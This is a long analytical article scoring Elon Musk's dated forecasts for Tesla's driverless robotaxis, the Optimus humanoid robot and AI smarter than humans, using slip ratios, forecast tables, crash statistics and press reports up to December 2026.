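In June 2025 Musk said the Austin service would tentatively start on 22 June, but warned that the date could change because Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety". The service started that day with a limited number of invited passengers, restricted hours, a restricted area and safety monitors in the cars. CNBC reported that the riders were mostly promoters of Tesla's products, its stock or Musk himself. Many of them posted videos of trouble-free rides, but other videos showed the cars entering the wrong lane, braking suddenly or letting passengers out in intersections. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thought it "awfully early to have a bunch of videos of erratic and poor driving". Alain Kornhauser of Princeton thought the car had handled the situations very well.

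Musk also said that on 28 June a Tesla would, for the first time, drive itself from the end of the production line to a customer's home. Tesla did this too, with a car that covered about 15 miles with nobody on board and, according to Musk, no remote assistance. Tesla then put the car back on the supervised software. This is the first forecast about driving without a supervisor that Musk clearly got right. It was an easy one because he made it only weeks ahead and Tesla needed just one trip, on a route it could prepare.

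In September 2025 Musk wrote that there "should be no safety driver by end of year". Tesla began carrying passengers without a monitor in some of its Austin cars around 22 January 2026, about three weeks late. Those rides also fulfilled the Texas half of his October 2024 forecast late, with a slip ratio of about 1.05. The California half failed, as Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service, which has run since July 2025, still had a safety driver in every car in late 2026.

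Measured from April 2019, when Musk forecast a million robotaxis for the following year, the first ride without a monitor took 81 months, and he had allowed a little over 20:

$$\text{slip ratio} = \frac{81}{20.3} \approx 4.0$$

At the same 2019 event, Musk said the cars would need no driver oversight by the second quarter of 2020. The ratio for that deadline is 5.7.

The improvement from 4 to 1.05 is real but smaller than it looks, because Musk made the later forecast much closer to the event and predicted only that Tesla would "start". One car carrying one passenger would have met that forecast, and Tesla could choose the streets, hours and weather. In January 2026 CNBC noted that the company had fallen far short of its 2025 expansion goals, and analysts at Deutsche Bank called the rollout "clearly tracking behind schedule".

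### Half the population, then a quarter of the country

In July 2025 Musk said Tesla would probably offer automated rides to half the US population by the end of the year. By then, Tesla offered rides only in Austin, with human monitors, and in the Bay Area, with safety drivers. Roughly 3% of Americans live in those two regions, so the forecast failed by a wide margin even if supervised rides count.

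In January 2026, he next predicted that by the end of the year fully autonomous vehicles would be in "dozens of major cities" and would cover at least a quarter of the country, and perhaps as much as half, if regulators allowed it. Tesla opened driverless service in Dallas and Houston in April, in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and in Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. Including Austin, that is eight cities in two states.

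Musk did not say whether he meant a quarter of the country's land, people or states. The eight service areas total about 1,370 square miles, or 0.04% of the country's land. Texas and Florida have about 16% of its population, so the forecast would fall short even if every resident of both states could order a ride, and most can't. The Tampa area covers only 24 square miles. Regulation explains little of the gap, because Tesla has permission to operate in Texas and Florida but serves only parts of its cities there. It also had approval for Las Vegas but had not yet launched there.

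Tesla itself planned in January to add seven cities in the first half of 2026. It had added two by the end of June and added the seventh on 9 November, about four months late. If any seven cities count, that is a slip ratio of about 1.9.

Musk had a better claim to blame regulators for his forecast about supervised FSD, since Tesla doesn't control their decisions, though he chose to predict when they would come. At Davos on 22 January 2026, he said he expected Europe and China to approve it by February (刘, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*). By the third quarter, Tesla had approval in nine EU countries (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk hoped for EU-wide and Chinese approval that month. The date had moved ten months in a little over ten months, a slip rate close to 1.

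### The score in early December 2026

| Said | Forecast | Deadline | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving starts in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Missed: Texas three weeks late, California not begun |
| Oct 2024 | Cybercab in production | End of 2026 | Met |
| Jan 2025 | Unsupervised paid service in Austin | June 2025 | Partial: on time, with monitors |
| Apr 2025 | Sleeping until arrival, in many US cities | End of 2025 | Missed |
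| Apr 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | Second half of 2026 | Open, far short |
| June 2025 | A car drives itself from factory to customer | 28 June 2025 | Met |
| July 2025 | Automated rides for half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised personal use in some places | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Owners can add their cars to the fleet | End of 2026 | Open; Tesla now expects 2027 |
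| Sept 2025 | No safety driver | End of 2025 | Missed: three weeks late for some Austin cars |
| Jan 2026 | Cybercab production starts | April 2026 | Met, at a very slow rate |
| Jan 2026 | Europe and China approve supervised FSD | Feb 2026 | Missed; nine EU countries since |
| Jan 2026 | Autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Open, far short |
| Jan 2026 | Service in dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | Open; eight metropolitan areas |

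Ten of the fourteen forecasts have resolved, and Musk got three of them right. Two of the three concern the same event, the start of Cybercab production, and all three are about Tesla doing something once or beginning to do it. He had warned that production would be very slow at first, so he deserves full credit for predicting the April start. Every forecast about how many people, places or cars the technology would reach has either failed or would need extraordinary growth by the end of December to come true.

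The four open forecasts expire on 31 December 2026. Like Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis, the forecast of millions of autonomous Teslas depends on a single software release. That release would reach Tesla's 1.7 million paying FSD customers. In October Tesla scheduled it for mid-2027, so the forecast will fail if Tesla's schedule holds.

### Cars, miles and rides

Passengers first rode in Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. Tesla then had 45 of them in a Texas fleet of about 420 cars, mostly Model Ys. By 21 October it was authorised to run 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys in the state without drivers, though not all of them were necessarily carrying passengers. Gene Munster, a fund manager who invests in Tesla, counted more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas on 3 December, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026).

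The 811 cars authorised in October are about 0.08% of the number Musk had forecast for 2020. They are also Tesla's own cars, operating inside geofences that the company opens city by city, whereas he had expected a software update to turn customers' cars into taxis.

The number of Cybercabs in Texas grew from 449 in October to 1,000 in December, doubling about every 37 days. That rate is a poor guide to later growth, because sustaining it until the fleet reached a million, in roughly a year, would require adding the last half million Cybercabs in five weeks.

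A legal dispute could stop the growth sooner. US rules generally require a foot-operated brake pedal, which the Cybercab lacks. A manufacturer can get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles without a steering wheel and pedals, but Tesla didn't apply for one and instead certified the car as compliant itself, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Robotaxis* (2026) explains. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an audit of that certification on the day the Cybercab entered paid service. If Tesla loses and needs an exemption, it will soon reach the 2,500-vehicle limit.

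The published mileage figures for the service appear to conflict, mainly because they cover different things. Two figures from July 2026 were 2.4 million miles and 380,000 miles. The larger covers paid miles, including those with a monitor or safety driver in the car. The smaller covers only unsupervised miles. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief gave the smaller figure on the 22 July earnings call. At most about a sixth of the paid miles were therefore unsupervised.

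Munster cites 2 million driverless miles as of 30 September, from Tesla's quarterly letter, while other accounts give 3.3 million unsupervised miles as of October. Both could be right if the fleet drove about 430,000 miles a week in the first three weeks of October. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken kilometres for miles, since 2 million miles is 3.2 million kilometres.

The December total doesn't depend on which explanation is correct. Munster gives more than 10 million driverless miles, and 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) also gives 10 million miles, or 16 million kilometres, so the unit is clearly miles. Eight million miles in the 64 days after 30 September is 125,000 miles a day. For an average fleet of about 1,000 cars, that is 125 miles per car each day, which is plausible for a taxi, especially as Tesla moved all eight areas to 24-hour service on 12 November.

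Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is still well ahead of Tesla. In October 2026 it said it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Alphabet's chief executive says it operates in 15 major US cities, while Rhein-Zeitung puts the number at about a dozen. Tesla's cars drove 875,000 driverless miles a week over the autumn. If the average trip is five miles and the cars never drive empty, that is roughly 175,000 rides a week, about a third of Waymo's number. Taxis drive empty between passengers, so the true autumn average was probably lower, though the most recent weeks were probably busier.

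Waymo, whose cars use lidar as well as cameras, also expanded city by city. Its lead suggests that driverless taxis were possible in these years, as Musk thought, but he was wrong about how soon Tesla would have them and about being able to launch everywhere at once.

### Crashes

In January 2026 Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about once every 55,000 miles, based on crashes reported to NHTSA and mileage Tesla had disclosed. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate about nine times as high. However, Electrek noted that many human crashes are never reported to the police, and that including them brings the human figure nearer to one per 200,000 miles. The robotaxis' rate would then be between three and four times as high.

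Even the second comparison is unreliable. Companies have to report fairly minor contacts, including those another driver caused, and the human average includes long motorway journeys, on which crashes are rarer per mile. These differences probably make the robotaxis look worse than they were. But a safety monitor was in the car for nearly all of that period and presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone may have been worse than the estimate. The fleet was also small, so a few crashes more or less would have changed the result considerably. The figure covers an early, supervised fleet and is weak evidence about the driverless one of late 2026.

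Tesla's own figures have the opposite bias. In July its AI chief reported "zero notable incidents" in the 380,000 unsupervised miles. He did not define "notable", and the distance is too short to prove much. A human driver who averages one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles would have a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

The company's later safety report, as summarised by 新浪汽车, is better evidence. Between 22 January and 18 October 2026, the robotaxis injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. The fleet drove most of its 10 million miles after 18 October, so these results probably cover around 3 million miles. With no injuries in 3 million miles, one can be 95% confident that the true injury rate is below one per million miles. Human drivers may well have a lower injury rate than that, since most police-reported crashes injure nobody. If there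 were no injuries in all 10 million miles, the upper bound would fall to one per 3.3 million miles.

Musk said on 3 December that Tesla knew of nobody injured while using the service, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*. That is encouraging, but it may cover only passengers, not people in the street or in other cars. Crash counts also miss some dangerous driving. In October, reports emerged that NHTSA was investigating allegations that the robotaxis ignore speed limits in school zones.

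At the shareholder meeting Tesla also presented figures showing that cars using its driver assistance have one ninth of the US average rate of major accidents. Those figures come from drivers who own fairly new cars and were watching the software, so they can't show how safe it would be without a driver watching.

### The dates for 2027

On the earnings call of 21 October 2026, Tesla answered a question about unsupervised driving in customers' cars with "middle of next year". Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reads this as the second quarter of 2027, though it could equally mean July or August. Another Electrek article from the same day, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027*, says the step would admit customers' cars to the geofenced robotaxi fleet. The cars would then drive unsupervised only where Tesla already runs a service, which would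 be much less than most buyers understand by self-driving.

In July 2025 Musk had said that unsupervised personal use would be available "in certain geographies" by the end of that year. If the two forecasts are for roughly the same thing, the date moved a year and a half in a year and a quarter:

$$\text{slip rate} = \frac{2027.5 - 2026.0}{2026.80 - 2025.56} \approx 1.2$$

The event is now further away than when Musk forecast it. He had also predicted that owners would add their cars to the fleet in 2026, saying "confidently next year." At the shareholder meeting he described the arrangement again but gave no launch date, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

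Tesla intends to sell a few Cybercabs to individuals in December 2026, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software. It could meet this target with a handful of sales. Buyers won't be able to drive the car themselves, and it will work only inside a geofence. Musk said Tesla was holding back partly because owners would need a way to recover a stuck car remotely, which he called "dangerous functionality" to give to everyone on the internet.

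Minutes before he discussed selling the Cybercab, Musk made his boldest driving forecast since 2019. He said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", Ehsan reports. He added that he would be shocked if it did not, and that regulators would decide where people could use it, according to a report by the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung.

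Because Musk gave a probability, this forecast is unusually easy to score. If it fails, its Brier score will be 0.98, almost the worst possible. Only one of his earlier self-driving forecasts in comparably strong language came true, a 2014 forecast about supervised driving on highways.

Musk has some new evidence for this forecast. Tesla's driverless mileage grew about fivefold in nine weeks, and the company had no working driverless service when he made his forecasts before 2026. But that service runs in two warm southern states, and in early December Musk was still writing that "highway operations are coming soon". Expanding from there to snow, unpaved roads and left-hand traffic on every continent within 13 months would be a far larger step than any the company has taken so far. A probability well below 10% seems reasonable for the forecast coming true.

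The word "work" may still let him claim success. If a government hasn't approved driverless Teslas, nobody outside the company can check whether they would work there, and Tesla could say at the end of 2027 that the software was ready and only the permits were missing. A fairer test would use places where the law already allows driverless cars. If a Tesla owner in Texas can sleep through a trip between any two addresses in the state by 31 December 2027, Musk will have been right about something important, even if owners can't yet do the same everywhere on Earth.

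## Humanoid robot targets

Tesla wants to use the AI methods it developed for its cars to control Optimus, its humanoid robot, which is about 173 cm tall. Musk says Optimus will probably be the biggest product ever made. A robot can be in production long before it is useful, so headlines that call Optimus "in production" are weak evidence of its progress.

There are four distinct milestones. A working prototype is one robot that can walk, wave or lift something in front of an audience. Production means a factory line makes copies good enough to be a product. Useful work means the robots do a job worth paying for without anyone controlling them remotely (teleoperation). Outside sale means customers who don't answer to Musk buy them. By early December 2026, Tesla had working prototypes and had started production. It had not shown that its robots did useful work, and it did not expect to deliver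 any to customers before late 2027.

### From prototype to production

Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot in August 2021 and said the company would probably have a prototype the following year. Several journalists doubted that a working robot would ever appear. On 30 September 2022, one prototype walked onto a stage and waved. Staff wheeled out a sleeker version that couldn't yet stand on its own. Musk had forecast only a prototype, so he was right. Other companies' humanoids had walked years earlier, which made this a safer forecast than most of his.

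In April 2022 he said he hoped to have Optimus ready for production by 2023, and claimed it would eventually do "anything that humans don't want to do". Tesla announced the start of production on 21 October 2026. If we allow him until the end of 2023, the slip ratio in months is

$$\text{slip ratio} = \frac{54.5}{20.8} \approx 2.6$$

In June 2024 Musk expected limited production in 2025, with more than 1,000 robots in Tesla's own plants, and possibly production for other companies in 2026. He later gave higher numbers. According to Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!* (2025), he said that Tesla's internal plan called for "roughly 10,000" robots in 2025 and that he thought it would end up with "several thousand". Finxter dates these remarks to October 2025, but they almost certainly come from the January call. The post lists them beside a forecast of $10 trillion in revenue, which Fortune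 (2025) includes in its summary of that call, and by October Tesla was abandoning much smaller targets.

The plan for 2025 shrank to 5,000 robots, with 50,000 to follow in 2026. Longport (2025) reported that Musk had abandoned the 2025 figure by October, mainly because of problems with the robot's hands. In *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, Hawkins (2026) thought it unlikely that Tesla had reached 5,000.

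Musk did better with a more modest forecast. In October 2025 he expected mass production to begin by the end of 2026, and Tesla repeated in January 2026 that its first production line would start before the end of the year. The line started, but its early output was hardly mass production.

The more precise date Musk gave in April 2026 is harder to score. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed both its Optimus lines, in California and Texas, as under construction. eWeek's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* reported that Musk expected the California line, in Fremont, to start in late July or August. On the July earnings call he said production would start "soon", but the next day PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026) described the robot as already in production. Tesla hasn't published the exact day production started. If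 it started just before the October announcement, Musk was about seven weeks late, with a slip ratio of 1.4. He may have been less late, or even on time.

### How many robots, and what they do

Tesla has not published a price or the number of robots it has built, and its October table of factory capacity listed Fremont's status as "initial ramp", according to Infobae (2026). Tesla calls the Fremont robots its first of production quality, which implies that every robot it built before 2026 was a prototype or a test unit. The forecast of limited production in 2025 therefore failed.

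Musk admitted on the earnings call of 28 January 2026 that the earlier robots were mainly for learning and data collection, not productive tasks, according to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)*. The tracker is a secondary source and may not give his exact words, but its account is consistent with later plans. Infobae reports that the first robots off the new line will also go through a training programme before doing productive work in Tesla's factories.

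Outsiders can't easily check the robot's progress, because Tesla has repeatedly postponed showing the third generation. It planned the unveiling for the first quarter of 2026, then for the middle of the year, and then for closer to production. Electrek (2026) quoted Tesla's explanation that competitors "do a frame-by-frame analysis" and copy what they can. This worry is plausible, but a company might also say this if its robot weren't ready. In October Musk promised a video within one or two months, or by about 21 December. If the video counts as the unveiling, the date slipped by almost nine months over a nine-month period, a slip rate of about 1.

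| Said | Milestone | Forecast or target | Deadline | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021 | Prototype | A prototype exists | End of 2022 | Met |
| Apr 2022 | Production | Ready for production | End of 2023 | Missed |
| June 2024 | Production | Limited production | End of 2025 | Missed |
| June 2024 | Useful work | Over 1,000 robots used in Tesla's plants | End of 2025 | Missed as useful work; no count published |
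| June 2024 | Outside sale | Possible production for other companies | End of 2026 | Open; Tesla now expects late 2027 |
| Jan 2025 | Production | Several thousand robots | End of 2025 | Missed, almost certainly |
| 2025 | Production | 50,000 robots in 2026 | End of 2026 | Open, out of reach |
| Oct 2025 | Production | Mass production begins | End of 2026 | Met for a slow start |
| Apr 2026 | Production | Fremont line starts | End of Aug 2026 | Probably missed, by seven weeks at most |

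As with robotaxis, Musk has been right about Tesla making or starting something, and wrong about quantity and usefulness.

### Demonstrations with hidden operators

In January 2024, Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers spotted a gloved hand at the edge of the frame making the same movements, which showed that a person was controlling the robot. Musk added in a follow-up post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, but people who saw only the video could reasonably have thought that the robot was close to doing useful work.

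In October 2024, Optimus robots mingled with guests at the event where Musk presented the Cybercab. They relied mainly on teleoperation to interact with the crowd, and critics complained that Tesla had not been open about this.

To fold a shirt, someone has to find the corners of a crumpled cloth, choose where to grip it and notice when it slips. In a teleoperated demonstration, a person does all of this and the robot only copies the movements. The video was good evidence about Optimus's motors and joints, but not about whether the robot could decide what to do. Viewers are likely to miss the difference because they judge robots as they judge people. A person who can fold a shirt can probably also hang up a coat, but a robot that folds a shirt under teleoperation may be unable to do anything once the operator leaves. It also saves an employer no labour, since someone still has to do the job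 remotely.

Teleoperation has legitimate uses, including recording examples for a robot to learn from. It misleads only when the audience doesn't know about it. After the shirt video, some competitors began labelling their demonstrations, and the Chinese company Astribot added a "no teleoperation" notice.

Doubts about Tesla's demonstrations returned in December 2025, when an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. Fortune (2025) reported that this and other incidents had led some people to question how autonomous the robot was. Its gesture looked much like an operator taking off a headset. A single clip can't prove that an operator was doing so, but the doubt was fair because Tesla had called the event "Autonomy Visualized".

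Musk now makes the critics' point about other companies. On the July 2026 call, according to the transcript from AllMind (2026), he said that the impressive robot demonstrations on the internet were "pre-programmed or remote controlled" and that no humanoid could do generalised tasks, a statement that also covers Optimus.

### Hands, wear and missing data

Musk has blamed the hands more than any other part. Engineers measure a hand's flexibility in degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways its joints can move. Optimus's hand had 11 in 2023, and Tesla showed a new one with 22 in November 2024. More joints allow a better grip but require more small parts, which must be strong, precise and durable in very little space. Two years later the hand was still the hardest part of the design, according to *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* in Teslarati, which usually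 writes favourably about the company.

A robot that does useful work also has to last. If a wheeled machine fails, someone can roll it away, but Musk pointed out that a humanoid that breaks down is 70 kilograms "and you've got to carry it out like a body". New Market Pitch says the third generation has 50 actuators, the motors that move its joints. Suppose each has a 99% chance of lasting a year and they fail independently. The chance that all 50 last the year is then

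$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

To raise this to 95%, each actuator would need a 99.9% chance of surviving. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a robot built from good parts can still be unreliable.

The factory has a similar problem. Musk said that "10,000 things" have to go right and that production will move only as fast as the slowest of them. Carmakers can buy wheels and mirrors from existing suppliers, but Tesla has had to create a supply chain for Optimus or make the parts itself. It certified three suppliers for mass production in September 2026. China's limits on rare-earth magnet exports were still causing difficulty in October, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

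The remaining obstacle is training data. Tesla's customers have bought millions of cars that record what the cameras see and how the driver responds. Optimus has no such fleet, because nobody will buy a robot that can't yet do much, and Tesla can't gather the data to make it useful until many robots are in use.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who took over the robot programme in 2025, described how the company hopes to escape this circle. First, Optimus learns from the workers in Tesla's factories, from internet videos and from a small number of careful demonstrations by a dedicated team. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a Business Insider report that trainers in Fremont wore helmets with cameras to record tasks.

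Next, many robots attempt the tasks themselves in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy. The AI that controls them learns from their successes and failures, a method known as reinforcement learning. Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this.

The Academy seems to have become more important to the plan during 2026. In July Elluswamy said it would help close "any minor form factor gaps" between robots and the people they imitate. By October Musk was saying that Optimus needed to "play at scale" to become really good at real-world tasks, which suggests that imitation alone had produced limited progress.

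Tesla can afford the Academy. At $30,000 a robot, the top of Musk's 2024 estimate of the eventual price, 20,000 robots would cost $600 million, about 2% of the more than $25 billion that Tesla planned to invest in 2026. Early units surely cost more, but Tesla could manage even five times that price. The harder part is giving the software a way to check whether it has succeeded, because reinforcement learning works only as well as that check. Checking that a box is on the right shelf is simple, but checking that a robot has cleaned a kitchen properly is much harder.

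### The forecasts for 2027

Musk now aims to build 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). This is better read as a target than a forecast, because on the October call he said only that reaching this rate would take at least another year. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) works out the annual equivalent:

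$$20{,}000 \times 52 = 1{,}040{,}000$$

The research firm Omdia estimates that all makers together shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Other estimates are somewhat higher, and the count depends on what qualifies as a humanoid. On Omdia's figure, Tesla would be building about 80 times as many robots a year as the whole industry shipped in 2025. Electrek reports that Boston Dynamics, a rival, plans a factory for 30,000 a year. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 1.9 million a year, so it would be making more than half as many robots as cars.

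The growth Tesla needs depends on its current output, which it does not disclose. If it was making 20 robots a week in October, reaching 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 would take ten doublings in 62 weeks, or one about every six weeks. Musk expects an S-curve, in which output rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and he warned in July that the early part would be "quite flat and long". The longer that part lasts, the faster output must grow afterwards to reach 20,000 a week in time. The chance of that seems lower than one in twenty.

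His latest statement is less specific. At the start of December he said Tesla could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). He gave no number, so there is no clear way to judge whether the forecast comes true. A thousand robots a week would be large-scale production for humanoids but only 5% of his target.

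Musk also expects Tesla to fix the remaining problems with design, reliability and service life by the end of 2027, and then to start delivering robots to other companies for dangerous and repetitive jobs. In June 2024 he said production for other companies would come in 2026. If that meant the end of 2026, the date has moved back one year in about 2.4 years, a slip rate of roughly 0.4. By his own statements, outside sales have therefore been getting closer, which was not true of unsupervised driving in customers' cars.

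Tesla has perhaps a one-in-three chance of making some outside deliveries, much better than its chance of reaching 20,000 robots a week, because a few robots would be enough. Robots delivered to SpaceX shouldn't count. A fair test would require a paying customer that Musk doesn't control and robots that work full shifts without remote operators.

Musk's billion-robot claim of September 2026 goes far beyond the output Tesla is aiming for at either factory. Tesla has designed the Fremont line for a million robots a year and hopes eventually to build 10 million a year in Texas. At those rates, the two factories together would take about 90 years to reach a billion, even if no robots wore out.

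### Would manufacturing skill be enough?

In 2025, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". One of his reasons is that robots are badly coordinated. He argues that people handle objects largely by touch, and that a video of someone working doesn't record what their fingers feel.

Chris Walti, who first led the Optimus team and left Tesla in 2022, says humanoids are "multiple orders of magnitude" harder than self-driving cars. He calls them a ninth-inning problem at a time when robotics is in the third inning. A car's software controls steering and speed and mainly has to avoid contact, while Optimus has to coordinate dozens of joints and constantly handle objects without dropping or breaking them.

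Both men co-founded companies that make other kinds of robot, so they have a commercial interest in this view. But Walti has inside knowledge of the early Optimus programme, and Musk's own account of the hand supports much of what they say.

The case for Tesla is that it knows how to mass-produce complicated machines, which most robotics companies have never done. It cleared the old car line in Fremont in 46 days, it designs its own AI chips, and its executives say the robot's production cost is heading towards that of a Cybercab. Wafa Johal, a robotics researcher at the University of Melbourne, was unimpressed by the robot after the 2022 demonstration but hopeful about the project. She thought Tesla had the resources and could mass-produce the robots "if development gets that far".

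Johal's condition matters most. Tesla's skill makes production more likely, but Brooks and Walti doubt that the robots will be able to do general work. They could all be right, in which case Tesla would be very good at making robots that few people need. The Academy partly addresses Brooks's objection, since a robot practising with its own hands can record forces that video doesn't capture, provided its fingers have good enough sensors. It does less to address Walti's, because more practice helps only if the hardware is good enough and the software can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar objects and rooms.

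Optimus could still earn money without being an all-purpose assistant. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, already works commercially in customers' warehouses, according to Electrek, and Figure AI has a pilot at BMW. Moving boxes along a known route requires much less dexterity than housework. If Tesla settled for jobs like that, Musk's date for outside deliveries would become more believable, but the market would be far smaller than the one he describes when he calls Optimus the biggest product ever.

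## Claims that AI will be smarter than any human

Musk has predicted since at least 2020 that AI will become smarter than a human. His forecasts about AI in general are in one respect easier to fulfil than those about cars and robots, such as a million Tesla robotaxis, because any laboratory could fulfil them, not just Tesla.

### The dated forecasts

In 2020 Musk told the New York Times, "We are headed toward a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans," and said this was "less than five years from now". Boys Who Cried AI, a small website that tracks predictions about AI, counts the forecast as wrong.

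In May 2022 Musk was more cautious. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that he told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely be here by 2029. An AI vastly smarter than humans would also be AGI, so his new date for the easier achievement was four years after his old date for the harder one.

In March 2024 Musk again predicted 2025, writing in a post that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" (quoted by Taylor in *2025 in AI predictions*). He repeated the forecast in April in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's wealth fund. Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that one of his reasons was the easing shortage of microchips. Another was that the hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year.

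This argument includes a growth rate for AI hardware but not the amount needed. At tenfold a year, AI would have had about 54 times as much hardware at the end of 2025 as in April 2024, and nobody knew whether an AI smarter than any human would need 50 times as much or 50,000 times. But if hardware was the main obstacle and the growth continued, that thousandfold uncertainty would shift the date by only three years. In that case, Musk could be badly wrong about how much hardware such an AI requires and still be off by only a few years, which was not true of self-driving.

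| Said | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | 2025 |
| May 2022 | AGI, "most likely" in Wadhwa and Marcus's paraphrase | 2029 |
| Mar 2024 | "probably be smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 |
| Apr 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 |
| Apr 2024 | AGI, defined as "smarter than the smartest human", "within two years" | April 2026 |
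| 2025 | "smarter than any human at anything", "next year for sure" | End of 2026 |
| Jan 2026 | "smarter than any human by the end of this year" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Aug 2026 | "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | End of 2027 |
| Sept 2026 | AI surpasses people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Musk made both April 2024 forecasts in the same interview. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter* quotes the one with a deadline of April 2026.

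At Davos in January 2026, Musk said "we might have" an AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, then added "no later than next year" (NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End*). He had been much surer in 2025, when he said "for sure" about the end-of-2026 deadline.

The September forecast was a reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had predicted in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reports that Musk called this too conservative. Chollet was talking about scientific disciplines, so Musk may have meant only those by "all fields".

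### How fast the dates have moved

Between April 2024 and January 2026, Musk's date for AI smarter than any one human had a slip rate of about 0.6. Starting from 2020 gives a lower rate. If he spoke in the middle of that year, his deadline was the middle of 2025, and by January 2026 it had moved a year and a half in about five and a half years:

$$\text{slip rate} = \frac{2027.0 - 2025.5}{2026.06 - 2020.5} \approx 0.3$$

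Using the August 2026 forecast as the end point raises the rate to 0.4. Musk's rates for unsupervised driving were mostly between 0.8 and 1.2, so by his own account superhuman AI has been getting closer considerably faster than unsupervised driving has.

Musk's predicted date for AGI, when he uses that term, has also moved earlier. It went from 2029 to the end of 2025 in less than two years, a slip rate of about −2. If he had kept the 2029 forecast, which he made in 2022, it would still be open today and would look much better than the forecasts that replaced it.

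The move to 2027 was less of a change than Marcus suggests, because Musk had already named 2027 as his outer limit at Davos. In August he made 2027 his main forecast, and in September he gave 2028 as the new outer limit. If he meant the end of 2028, the outer limit moved 12 months in the eight months from Davos to September, a slip rate of 1.5.

### All humans combined

Musk has separately predicted when AI will surpass all of humanity combined. In April 2024 he said that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed all humans in five years, or by 2029. At Davos he said "probably by 2030 or 2031, call it 5 years from now". In June 2026 he wrote that AI would likely pass the sum of human intelligence within four or five years (Ratnam, 2026). In July he told The Economist that it could happen in about five years, according to InfoQuest's *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI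 ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026).

Taking "five years" literally in April 2024 and July 2026 gives

$$\text{slip rate} = \frac{2031.6 - 2029.3}{2026.6 - 2024.3} = 1.0$$

In July 2026, Musk predicted that the event was as far away as he had predicted in April 2024, 27 months earlier. His June forecast is slightly better for him, because it was for four years later, in 2030. On that forecast, the predicted date would have slipped by a little under 0.6 years for each year since April 2024.

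Musk's forecast about all humans combined is easy to confuse with his forecast about any single human. The headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, leaves out the word "combined", so a reader who knew Musk's Davos forecast might wrongly conclude that he had postponed AI smarter than any one human to 2031.

Musk has never said how to tell whether the combined forecast has come true. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an open letter from the day after the 2024 interview, Marcus asked what "sentient compute" was. One possible test is to add up computing power, but a large total doesn't guarantee good answers, just as a million average chess players together don't play like a champion.

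Gizmodo quotes a more demanding version from 2024, in which AI has to be smarter than "all humans working together who are also using computers". But those computers can run AI. The AI would therefore have to beat a team of all humans and other AIs like itself, which it could do only if the humans made the team worse.

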